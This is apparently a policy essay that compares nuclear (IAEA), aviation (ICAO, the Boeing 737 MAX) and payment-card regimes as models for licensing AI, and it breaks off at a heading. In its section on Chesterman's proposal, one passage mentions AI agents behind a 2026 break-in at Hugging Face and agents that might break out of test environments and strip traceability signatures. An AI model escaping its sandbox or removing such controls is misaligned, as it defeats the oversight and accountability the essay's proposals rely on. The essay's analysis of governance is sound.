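In July Gromyko told a UN committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The Soviet position later softened, at least on paper. In October a scientific adviser warned that the country appeared to oppose verification altogether, according to documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but they would belong to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

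Baruch's opposition to the Soviet plan focused on the veto, but the veto may have been the issue that mattered least. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that even delegates who had applauded his speech complained in private that his veto clause was "unrealistic". Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war.

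At the end of December the Commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block them in the Security Council, and the plan was dead by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

Better diplomacy probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko was certain forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army and expected to keep their lead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

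A country that thinks it is far ahead has little reason to accept controls, and one that is behind may prefer to catch up first. Both attitudes would cause the same difficulty in negotiations over AI.

### What governments built instead

President Eisenhower offered a different bargain in 1953, in which countries would share peaceful nuclear technology and recipients would promise not to build bombs. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman 2021) recounts how this led to the founding of the IAEA in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed in 1968, gave the agency the job of checking that states without nuclear weapons did not divert material to make them. The nuclear powers kept their bombs and promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The IAEA's official history describes the agency as "essentially irrelevant" to the Cold War arms race.

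National governments kept the power to license reactors. A company that wants to run a reactor applies to its country's nuclear regulator, which can also order the reactor to close. The IAEA publishes non-binding safety standards that many states use when they write their own rules. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which the Soviet Union was slow to admit, states signed treaties that made some of this guidance compulsory. One treaty requires a state to report any accident that might spread significant radiation across its borders.

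The International Atomic Energy Agency is small for its responsibilities. In 2021 Chesterman wrote that it had around 2,500 staff and a budget of $700 million, and was less than a quarter of the size of Tokyo's fire department.

### How a safeguards inspection works

Safeguards are the checks the IAEA uses to confirm that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The state first declares its nuclear material and facilities and gives the agency design information for each site, so that inspectors know where material should be and how it moves.

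The operator of each site then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. It records what arrives and what leaves, and at least once a year it measures what is there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should end with 520 kg. If it ends with 519 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. Small gaps are normal, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks in the pipes. The IAEA uses 8 kg as the approximate amount of plutonium from which a country could make a bomb. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of only 0.1% is 8 kg, so accounts alone cannot rule out a theft.

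Seals and cameras help fill this gap. A broken seal shows that someone may have opened a container, and cameras record movements between inspectors' visits.

Inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports, check the seals, review the recordings and count containers. They also measure some of the contents themselves and take samples for laboratories to analyse.

If the results do not match the declaration, the agency asks the state to explain. Serious cases go to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states that Chesterman credits with making the IAEA more effective than most international organisations. The Board can tell the state to correct the problem, and it reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either.

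North Korea's case shows that detection and reporting can work well and still lead to little action. In 1992 it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the IAEA's analysis of samples pointed to several. North Korea refused inspectors access to two suspicious sites, and in 1993 the Board reported the country to the Security Council, which only called on it to comply. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

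Even these powers took years to develop. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, notes that the earliest safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. States did not agree on the model for today's inspections until the early 1970s.

### Who would hold the licensing power

Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would enforce a few worldwide prohibitions, or "red lines". States would ban weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, as well as AI that people might be unable to control or contain. They would also have to prevent the use of any AI system that nobody could trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. The agency would share information about rogue systems and coordinate the response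 to emergencies.

Chesterman suggested that AI systems could carry a digital signature that nobody is allowed to remove. Such a signature might have linked the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents sooner, but an agent able to break out of a test environment might also be able to remove it. Chesterman left licensing to national bodies and thought a register of every AI system would be unworkable.

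Belfield's "IAEA for AI" would also leave licensing to national regulators. They would start by requiring companies to announce large training runs. Later they could demand a risk assessment and eventually make companies get approval before training. The international agency would harmonise national standards, check compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI.

A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would help enforce the agency's findings. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The agency would not license companies itself, but it would have great influence over national regulators, because a licence to train a frontier model is of little use in a country that cannot buy the chips.

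Only the draft treaty gives the licensing power to an international body. The website of a book that argues against building superintelligence publishes it as If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its International Superintelligence Agency would treat training runs according to their size:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
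| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency reviews the run in advance and can refuse or pause it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the agency's council grants an exception by a two-thirds vote |

A government, rather than the developer, would apply for approval of a training run in the middle range, much as governments would have applied for reactor licences in 1946. It would send the agency the training code and let agency staff examine the data. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the agency could extend its review as often as it liked. It could also demand copies of the model during training.

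Belfield estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, twenty times the treaty's limit. The treaty would therefore stop frontier development and license only much smaller work. The agency would do its own inspections instead of accrediting private auditors. It could require monitoring devices on chips, but it would not supply companies with security software.

The draft's governing council would include the five permanent members of the Security Council, without a veto. If a country broke the rules, the council could call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centres, including those in countries that had never signed. These powers go well beyond the IAEA's and make it much harder to persuade governments to accept the draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial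 Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar halt and concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, recommends a network of national AI safety institutes. The network would oversee audits of models, security and company governance, and could pause development that it considered too risky. This power could function much like licensing, but several national institutes would share it.

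| Design | Who gives permission | What can happen to a violator |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | An international authority | Punishment that no state can veto |
| IAEA system | National regulators | Referral to the Security Council |
| Chesterman's agency | National bodies | Possible Security Council action in an emergency |
| Belfield's "IAEA for AI" | National regulators | Loss of access to advanced chips |
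| If Anyone Builds It draft | The international agency | Sanctions, sabotage or military force |
| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | A network of national institutes | An order to pause development |

### How far AI resembles nuclear energy

The nuclear system relies on scarce physical materials. Advanced chips are a good equivalent for AI, and their supply is in some ways easier to control. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of nuclear equipment on the main export-control list, but only one to three companies at many steps of the chip supply chain. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country cut off from new ones would fall behind even with a stockpile.

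A given number of chips, however, becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and engineering that change slowly, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given AI capability. If the requirement halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 6 × 10²³ in four years, which is below the draft treaty's ban threshold. An agency would have to keep lowering its limits, and each change could start a new political fight. Researchers also disagree on where to set the first limit. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

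The data centres used for large AI projects are also easy to detect. Belfield expects that by 2030 the largest training runs could need five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people, and a data centre of that size would be very difficult to hide from satellites. Finding out what its chips are doing is harder, because a data centre training a forbidden model can look much like one answering customers' questions.

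Lilienthal's group tried to avoid this problem by having inspectors look for things that should not exist. Data centres, however, exist lawfully in most countries. The If Anyone Builds It draft borrows part of the group's solution by requiring every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. A cluster above that limit anywhere else would be a violation, whatever its use.

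The number of companies is manageable too. Belfield thinks an agency could concentrate on the five to ten largest developers. This assumes that progress keeps depending on enormous training runs, and he accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that.

The location of those companies is a more serious difficulty. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that do not have nuclear weapons. An AI agency would need to inspect the countries with the most advanced AI, above all the United States and China, which are best able to refuse. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely. Such an agency could coordinate its members' rules but could not reassure them about China, their main rival.

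The IAEA's bargain is the hardest part of its model to reproduce. In the 1950s, countries without nuclear technology wanted reactors and had few ways to get them, so they were willing to promise peaceful use and accept some inspections in return for access. Today people in most countries can use AI through the internet. An agency could still offer those countries advanced chips, help building data centres and perhaps a say in how the technology develops.

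The leading countries have even less reason to bargain. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, additional weapons add little. AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful, so a country that agreed to stop would worry much more about a rival that kept going. Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology, so any deal between states would have to bind firms with large investments at stake.

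### Counting chips, copying models

Belfield argues that an "IAEA for AI" could monitor the training of frontier models, because training takes expensive chips in large buildings, and an agency can count the chips and visit the buildings. This is a reply to the common objection that AI is software, which people can copy at almost no cost. Belfield accepts that the objection holds for finished models.

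An agency could plausibly track advanced chips and check how they are used. Reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and the largest cloud providers, could support a basic register of the chips. An inspector could send a mathematical challenge to a randomly chosen chip and time the answer. A late answer might mean that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run or had been moved to another country. *If Anyone Builds It* adds measurements of power use and a method similar to a financial audit, in which the agency reruns some of the declared work on its own computers and compares the results.

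Most of these verification methods have not yet been shown to work against a government determined to cheat. They would also measure the wrong thing if the amount of computing power became a poor guide to danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that countries would ideally approve a safety case for each dangerous project, but it proposes checking compute thresholds instead because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to build verification around safety cases.

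Small clusters would remain a problem even if the counting worked perfectly. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would not need monitoring under the draft treaty. Together they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. The treaty bans further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP, so at full speed it would take them this long to reach the limit:

10²³ FLOP ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second) ≈ 6.3 million seconds ≈ 73 days

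At a more realistic 40% of full speed, it would take about six months. A small group that already had a powerful model could therefore break the treaty in an ordinary office, with too few chips to prompt an inspection.

Such a group would first have to get the model, and nuclear accounting would do little to prevent that. Accounting eventually reveals a theft of plutonium because some of the material is missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so inspectors could count every chip and file in the data centre and find nothing missing. Preventing that theft depends on the developer's access controls and monitors, and the IAEA offers no ready template for supplying them, because each state is responsible for guarding its own nuclear plants.

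## Civil aviation and the certification of states

Airlines fly between countries without an international licence. Each country licenses its own pilots and certifies its own aircraft, while the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes the standards and audits each country's regulator. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar arrangement for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Governments would find it easier to accept than an agency that licenses companies directly, but it would rely on the regulators of the few countries where frontier developers work. That reliance is a risk, because even a trusted regulator can approve an unsafe product, as one of the world's most trusted aviation regulators did with the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people.

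### Who does what

Fifty-two governments negotiated the Chicago Convention, civil aviation's founding treaty, in about a month in late 1944. Under the treaty (FCDO, 1953), the country where an aircraft is registered certifies that it is fit to fly and licenses its crew. Other countries must accept those certificates and licences if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. A Kenyan pilot can therefore land a Kenyan airliner in Paris without taking a French exam.

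A country can depart from a standard it finds impracticable, but it must tell ICAO, which tells every other member. If an aircraft does not meet an international standard when its country certifies it, the certificate must list the shortfalls. The aircraft may enter another country only with that country's permission.

ICAO launched its audit programme in January 1999, after widespread concern about weak national oversight, according to ICAO's *USOAP Background and Evolution*. By January 2025 the programme had covered 187 of ICAO's 193 members, and those 187 oversee 99% of international air traffic. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the auditors examine a government's laws, resources and capacity to oversee aviation, and leave the oversight of airlines and airports to that government. ICAO publishes the safety results and keeps the security results confidential.

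The worst result of an ICAO audit is a "significant safety concern". ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* defines this as a government's failure to provide enough oversight to ensure that ICAO's standards work in practice. A country can receive this finding even if its airlines are safe.

### What a failed audit does to airlines

ICAO cannot ground an airline, but other governments can keep it out of their airspace. In 2015 ICAO's auditors found a significant safety concern in the way Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea then stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which separately assesses foreign regulators against ICAO's standards, downgraded Thailand later that year. Thai airlines could not open routes to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in 2025.

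The European Union banned Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, from flying to its member countries between 2007 and 2016, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The ban initially covered every Indonesian airline because the EU doubted the country's regulator.

Under these penalties, an airline with excellent planes and pilots can lose routes because its government employs too few inspectors. But this gives the airline a reason to lobby for a stronger regulator, and ICAO helps governments that want to improve. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there until the country had resolved the concern.

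The penalties also limit regulatory competition, in which countries undercut one another's rules. A country could attract airlines with lax maintenance oversight, but those airlines would risk losing their foreign routes. The penalties have much less effect on airlines that fly only domestic routes. Shipping has a similar system, in which ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall below international standards.

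### How Boeing came to check its own work

The FAA approves the designs of American aircraft. It has limited staff, and for more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. At Boeing these employees, called authorised representatives, acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries, so they were in effect auditing their own employer.

The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk checks and review new or safety-critical designs itself. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX (32%). By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks (87%). In a Boeing survey that month, 39% of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure".

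The MAX updated a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position, changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, so a single faulty sensor could activate MCAS.

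The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, traced several points at which the FAA might have learned of the danger:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
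- In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A representative concurred.
- In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could cause trouble. Boeing delivered the plane with that weakness anyway.
- In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later the FAA granted Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed to this did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

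Not all of this broke the rules, since the representatives often had no duty to pass on what they knew.

When a manufacturer changes an approved aircraft, it has to show that the changed parts, and anything they affect, meet the regulations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded that this process worked for separate changes but did not adequately examine their combined effect on the whole plane and its crew. It also warned that an aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe.

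An AI regulator could easily repeat this mistake under ControlAI's plan for automatic approval of minor changes, since MCAS also looked minor on paper.

### Two crashes, and who acted first

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS began forcing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to use the switches that cut power to the tail control, and they landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings but did not mention the switches. The next day, with a different crew, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

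The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for this kind of failure, and let the plane keep flying. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

China grounded the MAX the next day. The EU, Canada and others followed, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March.

Other countries had relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, so the FAA's mistake spread to their airlines. But they still had their own regulators and could close their airspace, which let them ground the plane before the FAA did. If one international agency had certified the MAX, the same mistake would have spread just as far, and perhaps no other regulator would have had the authority to overrule the agency. This is a serious argument against giving a single agency the power to license AI developers.

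Investigators disagreed about how far delegation itself was to blame. The House committee's staff called it excessive and accused the FAA of regulatory capture. AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the joint review's finding that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is adequately involved. In this case it was not, and AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel found the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. Reuters quoted another finding, that Boeing's submissions contained no evaluation of MCAS "as a complete and integrated function".

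These findings are compatible, because a regulator can delegate checks safely if it knows enough to notice what the checkers have left out. Knowing that much would be hard for the kind of aviation-style AI regulator that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for, because so much of the expertise is inside the companies.

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA a say over which of their employees act on its behalf, and banned companies from interfering with those employees' work. The FAA continued to delegate certification work to manufacturers. Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to stop pushing the nose down repeatedly. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) found the new design safe, subject to further work that Boeing and the FAA then completed.

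Foreign regulators became less willing to rely on the FAA's judgment. In September 2020, officials and crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU met in London to review the new pilot training for the Boeing 737 MAX, Good Morning America reported. The FAA let the plane fly again that November and the EU followed in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume flights with it until January 2023.

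ICAO's audits would probably not have caught the problem. According to The Air Current, ICAO found no significant safety concerns when it later audited the FAA, while politicians and safety experts were criticising the FAA's oversight of Boeing. An audit of a country can show that its regulator has the right laws and enough inspectors, but it is much less likely to reveal that the inspectors have misunderstood one piece of software.

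### The International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues, who included researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Microsoft, propose an International AI Organization to certify countries. Under this approach, called jurisdictional certification, the organization would work with national regulators on minimum standards, then check whether each country had adopted and could enforce them. It would cover only civilian AI, because they expect agreement on military AI to take much longer.

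In one version of the standards, each government would issue three kinds of licence, much as in ControlAI's plan. Developers would need one for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies that train such models would need another, based on their security and their record of following the rules. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a third, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

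Those two numbers do not fit together well. At full speed, a data centre with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach the training threshold in:

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁸ FLOP per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 12 days

In about two weeks, a data centre just below the limit could therefore train a model that needs a licence, and its operator would not have to check whether the developer had one. The paper offers both numbers only as examples, and suggests that a limit on total computing speed might work better than a count of chips.

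Members would enforce certification through trade. They would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips and other inputs for AI. Governments are often reluctant to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would prefer that others bear the cost. The proposal would therefore make enforcing the bans a condition of certification, so a member that failed to enforce them would risk losing its own certificate.

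The authors accept that this could make the scheme fragile. If an important market left, the others might abandon the compulsory bans, and the agreement might collapse. They also expect the stricter version to be harder to launch. A shorter article by Trager, Kreps and Harack, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggests starting with just a few major players.

### When joining pays

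Suppose Arden is a certified country and Belmar is not. The countries and figures are invented. Belmar's companies make $10 billion a year in profit from exporting products that contain AI, and 30% of that comes from Arden. Meeting the organisation's standards would cost Belmar $4 billion a year, including the business it would lose by giving up its lax rules.

Belmar gains from joining if:

(certified share of exports × export profit) + cost of losing chips > cost of meeting the standards

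If Arden bans only imports, staying out costs Belmar $3 billion, which is less than the $4 billion cost of joining, so Belmar stays out. But if Arden also makes the advanced chips Belmar needs, and losing them would cost Belmar another $2 billion, staying out costs $5 billion and joining is cheaper.

More members would have a similar effect. The table gives Belmar's yearly gain or loss from joining.

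| Share of Belmar's export profit from certified countries | Import ban only | Import and chip bans |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$1 billion | +$1 billion |
| 60% | +$2 billion | +$4 billion |

The first members therefore have the hardest job. The bans also hurt Arden, because its chip makers lose a customer and its shoppers lose some cheap products. It has to bear these losses while the scheme is still too small to attract many others, unless it controls something they badly need, most obviously chips.

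A third country, Corvia, has the same exports but a huge home market and its own chip factories. The standards would apply to its whole AI industry and cost it $20 billion a year. Even if every foreign customer were in a certified country, staying out would cost Corvia only $10 billion. On these numbers, Corvia would never join for the sake of trade alone.

### Licensing countries or licensing companies

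Secrecy is a strong practical reason to certify countries rather than companies. An international inspector who can judge whether a frontier model is safe may also learn how to build one. Trager and colleagues propose that national regulators deal with the companies, so that fewer secrets reach foreigners. Direct licensing would put international staff inside American and Chinese laboratories, which neither government is likely to allow.

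The standards would still reveal some secrets. To set a compute threshold, for example, the organisation might need to know how efficient the best training methods have become. The paper suggests copying the IAEA, which limits access to intelligence from member states to a few staff and punishes leaks. A country could also recommend a standard without explaining it, though others might then be reluctant to adopt it. The paper acknowledges that these measures would not fully solve the problem.

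The faster approach depends on the task. A national regulator can order a company to fix a dangerous flaw the same day, without waiting for an international body. Changing the rules everywhere would take longer, because each country would have to update its own. A single licensing agency could change the terms of every licence at once, if its members had given it that power and did not contest each decision.

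Direct licensing has a clearer advantage in expertise, because 190 national regulators would otherwise compete for the same few specialists. Trager and colleagues propose letting a country ask the organisation to monitor its companies, while the country keeps the power to punish them. This would help small countries a great deal but do little about the most dangerous systems, because the countries with frontier developers would probably insist on doing their own monitoring.

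The main danger in certifying countries is that a member will enforce the rules laxly. Suppose Belmar joins under both bans, with 30% of its export profit at stake, and then enforces the rules half-heartedly, at a cost of $2 billion instead of $4 billion. Its yearly gain from membership rises from $1 billion to $3 billion. If the organisation shut Belmar out for a year each time it discovered this, lax enforcement would still pay unless the chance of discovery exceeded two thirds. Longer exclusions would deter Belmar better, but members would be slower to impose them on an important trading partner.

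One country with lax regulators could do more damage in AI than in aviation, because other countries can refuse to let a badly maintained plane land but cannot easily keep out a dangerous model. With a single licensing agency, there would be no lax national regulators.

Aviation's record gives the proposal some support. Trager and colleagues note that the number of airliner accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of the convention, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and training explain much of that, so it is hard to know how much ICAO contributed. They also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering and publicly lists the weakest. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is better evidence that pressure on governments can change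 their rules, though Trager and colleagues concede that the task force's effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

### Trade law and the countries outside

The import bans might break the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which limit discrimination between countries. Trager and colleagues reply that the rules allow restrictions necessary to protect life and health, and have a separate exception for essential security interests. To decide whether a restriction is necessary, WTO judges consider how important its goal is, how much it contributes to that goal, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think that protecting people from AI's dangers is easily important enough. They expect the bans to pass the other tests if they follow an agreed international standard and reduce the danger.

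A ban on dangerous models would probably survive a legal challenge, but a careful company in an uncertified country would have a good case against a ban on its products. Banning them would do little for safety, and an importing country could inspect the company instead. Allowing such inspections would make the scheme easier to defend in court, but it would also weaken the scheme, because the company would have less reason to press its government to join.

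The bans would be harder to enforce than to justify. Officials can easily tell which country an airliner comes from, but they cannot tell by looking at a car whether its designers used a model from an uncertified country. The paper acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods, and points to digital marks that record where a file came from. These would help honest sellers prove that they had followed the rules, but a dishonest seller could remove them or lie about which model it had used. The bans would work best on chip exports and on large companies that sell AI openly.

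The hardest objection concerns countries like Corvia. ICAO's audits have force partly because the United States, the EU and China all use its standards to decide who may fly to them. Trager and colleagues accept that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation. They suggest reserving seats on the organisation's board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. They also suggest that a small group of countries could start alone and admit others later.

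A board seat would give the United States or China more influence over the standards, but it would not make them much easier to follow. If only one of them joined, the other could certify its own trading partners under weaker rules. Smaller countries would then have to choose between two markets, and a developer that disliked the stricter rules could operate under the weaker ones.

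## Payment card security under one private council

Five card companies have run a worldwide security standard since 2006 without a treaty. The council they own writes the standard, approves the firms that check businesses against it, and lists devices and software that meet it. The council leaves enforcement to card companies and banks, which can fine a business or stop it from taking cards. An AI agency without legal powers would need others with similar power over developers to enforce its rules. Certification also has limits, since two of the card system's largest breaches hit companies that had passed an assessment within the previous year.

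### What the council does

American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa announced the Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council in September 2006, in the council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006). The founders own the council in equal shares, and each has made the standard part of its own security programme, according to the council's *Founding Members*. The founders set its policy with some later members. Other organisations can pay to join and elect a board of advisors, which comments on the standards.

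The standard has twelve main requirements, on subjects such as network security, access control, testing and staff. It applies to every business that stores, processes or transmits card data. A business that cannot meet a requirement as written may use another method if it shows that the method achieves the same goal.

The PCI Security Standards Council charges most of the organisations it deals with. In early 2025 a firm that wanted to scan websites for security flaws paid $13,500 to take the council's test, and the same amount each year to stay on the approved list. The highest class of membership costs between $20,000 and $50,000 a year, depending on the member's revenue. An AI agency could fund its accreditation work in the same way, though it would lose income whenever it removed a bad auditor from its list.

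The list of approved products is the closest the council comes to distributing security software. Competing companies make the products, and shops choose among them. A flaw in one card terminal therefore affects only the shops that use it, but the council cannot send out a repair itself. Makers must report changes to the council. For one kind of software that checks the identity of online shoppers, the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Programs Fee Schedule* sets a listing fee of $3,000 and a fee of $550 for each change the council accepts, even one with no effect on security. Monitoring software for AI would probably change much more often than this software.

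### How a shop is assessed

Suppose an online shop takes 500,000 card payments a year. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes the security requirements it would have to meet.

Fernley's bank requires proof that the shop meets the standard. Fernley first fills in a questionnaire about its own security. It then hires an approved scanning firm, whose software probes the website from outside for known flaws. The scanner scores most flaws from 0 to 10 for severity, and Fernley must repair any that score 4 or more, and some others that the standard names. When the site passes, Fernley sends the results and the questionnaire to its bank. It repeats the process every quarter.

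If Fernley grew to more than six million payments a year, it would also need an on-site audit by a council-approved assessor. The assessor would examine Fernley's networks and databases, check that it had installed security updates, and interview staff. Payment processors, which handle card payments for many shops, have an on-site assessment every year. Mastercard lists the processors that have passed in its *SDP Compliant Registered Service Provider List*, which it updates monthly.

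Most shops are too small to need the audit, so the system depends heavily on their honesty. The most detailed questionnaire has 340 questions. Rahaman and colleagues found that 271 of them concern company policies and features that no outside scan can check. A scanner could check 31 of the remaining 69, so a shop could answer about nine in ten questions falsely without a scan exposing it.

### A shop built to fail

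In 2019 Rahaman and colleagues tested six scanning services, four of which the council had approved. They built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of them detectable from outside. They then repaired only the flaws each service required them to fix, and rescanned until the shop passed.

| Scanning service | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 21 | 7 |
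| Approved | 16 | 15 |
| Two approved services sharing one scanner | 17 | 18 |
| Not approved | 16 | 20 |
| Not approved | 7 | 25 |

A few of the remaining flaws were too minor for the standard to require repairs. But all six services passed the shop while it still sent login details over unencrypted connections.

Some of the missed flaws are hard to detect, and four general website scanners did little better on them. The two approved services that shared a scanner had less excuse for passing the shop, because they noticed that its database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure. Shops choose and pay their scanning services, so a strict service may lose customers.

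The council told the researchers that it keeps changing its own test so that scanning firms cannot learn the answers, and that it warns or removes firms after feedback from their customers. This feedback probably catches firms that wrongly fail shops, but it is less likely to catch firms that pass shops too easily, because those shops have little reason to complain.

The researchers also checked 1,203 real shopping and payment sites and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have made them fail a scan. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the most common flaw, on 760 sites, was loading scripts from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered them, and only one of the six services had detected that in the test. The researchers also assumed, without confirming, that most of the sites had passed a scan. The 169 sites that sent sensitive information unencrypted are better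 evidence of a serious problem. There seems to be no reliable public figure for compliance in 2025 or 2026, so it is hard to know how much has changed.

### Enforcement by contract

The council only sets the rules. Card companies, processors and banks enforce them and charge the penalties, according to SecureTrust's *PCI non-compliance fee*. Card companies require banks to comply as a condition of membership, and the banks write the standard into their contracts with shops. A shop that cannot show its bank the right documents may pay a recurring fee, and could eventually lose the account it uses to take card payments.

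US federal law does not require compliance with the standard, although a few states' laws refer to it. Rahaman and colleagues found no direct legal penalty for lying on the questionnaire. The main risk is a fine from a card company if a breach later exposes the lie.

This private system works because a handful of companies control the card networks, and most shops would lose a lot of business if they could not take cards. It also works because those companies and their member banks have a strong motive to act, since banks pay to refund fraudulent charges and replace stolen cards.

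The threat of exclusion is weaker against a large company, as the Heartland breach showed. Heartland Payment Systems, the sixth-largest payment processor in the United States, passed its assessment in April 2008. On 20 January 2009 it announced that intruders had broken into its systems. According to a court document cited in Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Heartland Payment Systems*, hackers stole more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and another company, Hannaford, combined.

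Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant processors and put it on probation. It still let the company process payments under stricter conditions, Electronic Payments International reported. Heartland passed a new assessment and was due back on the list on 4 May, less than two months after Visa removed it. MasterCard fined Heartland for allegedly responding badly when it discovered the breach, and Heartland called the fine "illegal".

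The financial cost was more serious, and by May 2010 Heartland had recorded $139.4 million in expenses from the breach. These included a settlement of nearly $60 million with Visa. Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement* (2010) describes the settlement as a fund for banks that had issued the affected cards. Cutting Heartland off completely would also have hurt the shops that depended on it. A regulator would face the same problem with a frontier developer whose models run inside thousands of other businesses.

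### Target's clean assessment

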